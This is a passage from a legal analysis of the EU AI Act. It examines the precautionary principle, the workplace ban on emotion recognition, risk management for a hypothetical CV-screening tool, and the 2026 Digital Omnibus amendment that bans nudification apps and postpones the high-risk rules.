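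Vargas and De Gregorio argue that EU digital law has moved away from precaution and now judges risk by constitutional values, such as fundamental rights and democracy, instead of scientific evidence. Algorithmic bias has no unit of measurement comparable to the micrograms per cubic metre used for air pollution. Digital law also leaves much of the risk assessment to the companies themselves, whereas a public agency decides whether a medicine can go on sale. It usually imposes a duty to reduce the risk rather than a ban.

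Grozdanovski and De Cooman reached a similar view of the Commission's 2021 proposal. They found that the risks it covered were mainly violations of rights, which are hard to quantify, and that the Commission had disregarded evidence from its own public consultations on several important points, including whether to regulate AI through one general law or sector by sector.

These points are strong for hiring or credit software but weaker for AI in medical devices and machinery, where the danger is physical. The contrast with older risk regulation is also too sharp. Values were always part of precaution, because *Pfizer* left the choice of an acceptable risk to political institutions. Vargas and De Gregorio themselves describe the principle as a response to the limits of calculation. It is more telling to ask whether anyone made a proper scientific assessment before the political choice.

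Gulotta thinks the Act should be more precautionary. Her example is deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people) on platforms that children use. The psychological effects are unknown, and she doubts that the Act's labelling rules are enough, so the EU might keep deepfakes off these platforms until it knows more. At one point she suggests that precaution may mean refraining from a technology that could seriously undermine fundamental rights until it is scientifically certain that people can use it safely.

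Read literally, that comes close to the zero-risk standard that the court rejected in *Pfizer*. The judges in *Waddenzee* did demand something near certainty, but they were applying a directive that already required authorities to rule out damage. The AI Act has no general rule of that kind. Gulotta accepts that purely hypothetical risks do not count. Her more moderate claim, that the evidence needed to justify action can vary with the value or right at stake, is easier to defend.

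### Emotion recognition at work

The Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace is a useful test of these positions. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's voice or face. A call centre, for example, may not use software that listens to its employees and flags anyone who sounds angry.

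The ban has some support at the first step, the scientific assessment, but the evidence is thin compared with the virginiamycin file. Recital 44 refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person is not consistent. The Commission also points to a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues on the difficulty of inferring emotions from facial movements. But this evidence is about whether the software works, and it includes no estimate of how many employees would suffer or how badly. The Commission did not write its impact assessment to justify the ban, because the ban was not in its 2021 proposal. Parliament added the ban to its own version later.

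The risk is still more than conjecture, because unreliable software will mark some calm employees as angry, and it will discriminate if it misreads some groups more often than others. The legislature also did not aim for zero risk. The ban does not cover detecting a driver's fatigue, because fatigue is a physical state, and the Commission says the same call centre may track its customers' anger.

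Proportionality is more difficult. Parliament and the Council could have classed the software as high-risk and set conditions for its use, as they did for emotion recognition elsewhere. They banned it instead because of the imbalance of power at work, where an employee can hardly refuse to be monitored. A court looking for manifest error would probably accept that reason.

Under the exemption for customers, a call centre may analyse a customer's voice but not an employee's. The scientific doubts apply equally to both, so they cannot explain the difference. The explanation is a judgement about power and dignity, as Vargas and De Gregorio's account would predict. Gulotta's approach would make the exemption harder to justify, though a regulator would first have to assess the risk to customers separately.

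The last step, review, supports the same conclusion. If research had shown that resistance to virginiamycin could not spread to people, the reason for that ban would have disappeared. If research made emotion recognition accurate, the objection about reliability would weaken, but the objection about privacy would grow stronger because employers would learn more about what their employees feel.

The ban on emotion recognition is therefore only partly precautionary. It responds to doubts about the science, but its main justification would hold even if those doubts were resolved. The Act's aim of a high level of fundamental rights protection also has an effect that does not depend on scientific uncertainty, because the European Commission relies on it to read the medical and safety exception narrowly. On that reading, an employer cannot use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression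 among staff.

No court has yet had to apply this reasoning. The prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities had announced no enforcement action about a year after the prohibitions took effect.

### The benefits that precaution gives up

Burnout detection also illustrates a common objection to the precautionary principle, that applying it means counting a technology's dangers and ignoring what people lose without it. If a reliable tool could find depressed employees early, banning it could harm the health of some of them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the principle are self-defeating, because regulation creates risks too, so a rule against taking any uncertain risk would forbid both action and inaction. Vargas and De Gregorio cite his work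 among others that question the principle's effect on innovation.

EU law does not use that version of the principle. The Commission's 2000 communication requires a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and the court in *Pfizer* treated such a comparison as part of proportionality. A regulator who ignored the benefits lost through precaution would therefore be applying the principle badly. Gulotta accepts that precaution may slow innovation, but argues that it is sometimes the only way to prevent violations of fundamental rights.

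This answers Sunstein's charge of incoherence but does not ensure a sound comparison. With virginiamycin, the institutions could weigh faster livestock growth against a danger to human medicine, and a high level of health protection clearly favoured protecting human medicine. With burnout detection, employees' health is a reason to allow the tool and their privacy a reason to ban it. The Act provides for a high level of protection of both and does not rank them. The Commission's narrow reading favours privacy. That is defensible while the software is unreliable, but it would need a fuller justification if the software became accurate enough to help people.

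## How does the requirement show in the Act's risk categories and their 2026 amendment?

The ban on emotion recognition at work is one of the strictest restrictions in the AI Act, and most AI systems face no comparable restriction. The Act sorts systems by risk, which Article 3(2) defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A rare but deadly fault can therefore count as seriously as a frequent, minor one. The Act has no formula for combining probability and severity and no unit for measuring severity, and its definition of risk leaves out a system's benefits.

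### The categories

| Category | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Emotion recognition at work, social scoring | Nobody may sell or use AI for the practice, apart from narrow exceptions |
| High-risk systems (Article 6) | CV screening, AI safety components in medical devices | Providers must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy |
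| Systems with transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content |
| All other systems | Spam filters, video games | Almost no duties under the Act, except to support AI literacy among staff |

Commentators usually call the last two categories "limited risk" and "minimal risk". General-purpose models have separate rules, because a model that can write both poems and malware has no single use to classify. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties concerning systemic risk.

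As Jacobs's point about restrictive measures implies, the aim of a high level of protection helps to justify the strict duties near the top of the table. If a provider complained about the cost of testing hiring software, a court would weigh that cost against an ambitious aim. The same cost would be hard to justify for a spam filter, which can do little harm. Proportionality therefore confines the strict duties to the uses that need them. But neither principle determines exactly which uses those are, so Parliament and the Council had to choose which to list.

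### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, scores each applicant out of 100 and shows recruiters the top 20. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the list includes tools that analyse and filter job applications.

The provider might still claim an exemption. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that meets one of four conditions and poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. One condition is that the system only performs a preparatory task, and the provider could argue that scoring is preparatory because a recruiter makes the final choice.

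That argument should fail. A tool that materially influences hiring may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision, according to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026). The guidelines are only a draft, but the Act itself makes a listed system high-risk whenever it profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling to include the automated evaluation of someone's likely performance at work, which is the purpose of the score. Software that only converted CVs into a common format would have a better claim to the exemption.

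Article 9 then requires the provider to manage risks for as long as the tool is in use. With invented figures, the process might go like this:

1. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It finds that the tool wrongly rejects 9% of qualified applicants over 50, compared with 5% of younger ones.
2. It estimates the risks in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, such as recruiters never looking beyond the top 20.
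3. It reduces the risks through design as far as technically feasible. After it removes graduation dates and retrains the tool, the error rate for older applicants falls to 6%.
4. It controls what remains, perhaps by prompting recruiters to read a random sample of rejected CVs.
5. It gives employers the information they need, including error rates for particular groups where appropriate, and offers training if necessary.
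6. It decides whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after these measures, is acceptable for each hazard and for the tool as a whole.

Data from actual use may later reveal new risks, and the provider must then go through the process again.

In this example the tool still wrongly rejects 600 of every 10,000 qualified applicants over 50, 100 more than it would at the younger group's rate. The Act may nevertheless allow its sale. A "high" level of protection does not mean freedom from risk, and it did not mean that in *Safety Hi-Tech* or *Pfizer* either.

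Article 9(5) requires only that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". It does not set a threshold or specify who decides. The provider makes the first judgement. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, though a national authority can investigate a hiring tool later. The provider's judgement would not settle a discrimination claim.

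Some legal scholars object that a fundamental right is either violated or not, so there can be no acceptable amount of violation. This is a good objection to excusing an individual violation, but it is less persuasive against approving a product, because nobody knows before the sale which applicants the tool will treat unfairly. The provider can only estimate how many and try to reduce the number.

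### What makes a residual risk acceptable?

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann borrows from safety regulation the test that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". The test requires a provider to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. Teichmann would also adjust the requirements on data, transparency, human oversight and robustness to how severe and uncertain the possible harm is.

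Under this test, the provider would have to retrain the software a second time if that would cheaply close the remaining gap between age groups, but could probably leave the gap if the only remedy were to replace the software with a team of human readers. The test requires providers to explain which improvements they rejected and why, which is more useful than just stating that the risk is acceptable.

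Article 9(5) looks stricter than Teichmann's test, because it requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible" and does not mention cost. But Article 9(3) covers only risks that design or technical information can "reasonably" mitigate, which may allow providers to consider cost.

Teichmann acknowledges that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias, and that developers, standards bodies and regulators will have to make ethical choices. A court could rely on the aim of a high level of protection to read Article 9 strictly, as the judges did with the exemption conditions in the DecaBDE case. That would help against a provider that ignored an easy fix, but it would not settle whether a gap of one percentage point is too large.

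### When the aim becomes a binding limit

Articles 6 and 7 turn the aim into a firmer rule for the Commission. They let it adjust the high-risk category by delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of a law, but only under certain conditions:

- **Adding or changing an exemption.** Article 6(6) requires "concrete and reliable evidence" that some systems within Annex III pose no significant risk.
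- **Deleting an exemption.** Under Article 6(7) the Commission must do this if concrete and reliable evidence shows that it is necessary to maintain the level of protection.
- **Removing a use from Annex III.** Article 7(3) allows this only if the system no longer poses significant risks and the removal does not lower the overall level of protection under EU law.

Article 6(8) adds that no change to the exemptions may decrease the Act's overall level of protection. The consolidated text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendment left these paragraphs unchanged.

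The limits are easier to apply than Article 114(3), because a court can compare the position before and after the change without deciding what counts as "high". They also cover fundamental rights. Suppose the Commission exempted CV tools that rank applicants but don't reject them. Someone ranked 400th for a single job has in effect been rejected, so the exemption would remove protection even though the risk remained.

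Because of the word "overall", the Commission might claim that a gain elsewhere made up for the loss. Article 7(3) is also looser than Article 6(8) in one respect. It refers to protection under EU law as a whole, so the Commission could remove a use from Annex III if another EU law protected people equally well.

Parliament or the Council can object to a delegated act before it takes effect. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, although acts already in force remain valid. Under Article 263 TFEU, either institution or any member state can ask the EU courts to annul an unlawful delegated act. Sweden, Denmark and Parliament won such actions in the paraquat and DecaBDE cases.

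A rejected applicant or a campaign group would struggle to bring the same action, because private parties normally have to show that the measure directly concerns them. It would be more realistic for them to raise the issue in a national court case, since the court can refer a question about the act's validity to the Court of Justice.

### Are the categories really based on risk?

Critics argue that the Act considers the risks of AI without weighing its benefits. EU rules on medical devices, by contrast, let a manufacturer justify some risks by the benefits to patients. Under those rules, a program that reads scans very accurately might be acceptable even if nobody can fully explain its results. It is unclear whether the AI Act permits the same trade-off, since Article 9 does not mention benefits.

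The criticism does not apply to the whole Act. Under Article 7(2)(j), the Commission must consider the size and likelihood of a system's benefits when it decides whether to change Annex III. But the role of benefits in assessing an individual product is uncertain.

Grozdanovski and De Cooman's criticism that the Commission's proposal rested on thin evidence is harder to answer. Parliament and the Council later added prohibitions and high-risk uses with little explanation. Article 7(2) contains sensible criteria for revising the list of high-risk uses, but no official document shows how anyone applied them to the original list. The Commission now needs concrete and reliable evidence to widen the exemptions from a list that the legislature drew up largely by political compromise. This requirement favours protection when there is doubt, but it may also preserve mistakes in the list.

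The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III only within the areas already listed there, such as employment, education and policing. A companion chatbot for lonely teenagers falls outside those areas. However strong the evidence of harm, the Commission could not make such chatbots high-risk by adding them to the annex, and would have to propose new legislation.

### The 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and the Council have already had to legislate for one new danger, "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, bans these apps and postpones the high-risk rules. Its legal basis is Article 114, so the requirement of a high level of protection applied to the Commission's proposal.

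The new ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell a system intended to make either kind of material, or a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make this material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

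The legislature used an ambitious aim to justify the ban, then tailored it. In the recitals, it defends the ban as a proportionate limit on free expression and business, partly because the ban excludes cartoonish images and consensual material. For general image generators, safeguards can be adequate if they follow the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of abuse, so some residual risk is acceptable even among the prohibited practices.

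The postponement goes in the other direction:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as CV screening | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Products and safety components under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The European Parliament and Council give practical reasons for postponing the date in recital 40. Technical standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up national authorities, and keeping the original date risked significantly higher costs. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause on similar grounds, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission was responsible for some of the delay. Its guidelines on high-risk classification were due by 2 February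 2026, but the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) did not appear until May.

### Is it lawful to postpone protection?

Article 114(3) concerns the level of protection and does not mention timing. Because the high-risk rules had never applied, the delay took away protection that people expected, not protection they already had. Rules without standards or regulators would also, arguably, have protected few people in practice. A court looking for manifest error would very probably accept these reasons. The two-month period for suing directly has passed, so a new challenge would have to come through a national court.

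The case against the delay is stronger as policy than as law. A rule that starts in December 2027 does not help someone whom a hiring tool unfairly rejects earlier that year. Recital 2 claims that the amendment does not reduce the level of protection that the Act's provisions "seek to achieve", but this describes the Act's goal rather than the protection people have in the meantime. Member states cannot easily fill the gap if the Act already prevents them from passing their own rules for these tools.

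The reasons for the delay also do not apply to every duty that Parliament and the Council postponed. Some of these duties fall on deployers rather than providers, and an employer does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is helping to assess them. The legislature could have kept the simpler duties on the original timetable, although few authorities would have been in place to enforce them.

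For some products the effect will last beyond the new dates. Under recital 39, if a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it may keep selling the same type and model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A company could launch its CV tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Most software changes often, which limits the problem, but the exemption gives providers a reason not to update old designs.

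Article 114(3) helps least in the areas where the delay does the most harm. It covers medical devices, which already have to pass safety checks under their own EU rules, but not discriminatory hiring software, which has no comparable check before sale.

### Were the changes only cosmetic?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite side. She thinks the Act overregulates by demanding too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave the EU more time. She is largely right about the CV tool, since its provider has 16 more months to comply but the same risk management duties.

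The changes go further for makers of physical products. The new definition of a safety component excludes AI that only adds convenience or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties can be limited where EU product laws already offer equivalent protection, without lowering the Act's overall level of protection. The same limit applies to the exemptions in Article 6.

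The amendment also moves machinery out of most of the Act and into the machinery safety regulation. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Commission had proposed to amend only the AI Act and an aviation law, so the machinery change was added later. Although the change concerns safety, it was therefore subject only to the weaker duty in Article 114(3), to seek a high level of protection.

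As a safeguard, Parliament and the Council obliged the Commission to write requirements for AI in machinery that give a level of protection consistent with the Act's. These must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late again, a factory robot with an AI safety component could fall outside the Act's high-risk requirements before the replacement rules are ready.
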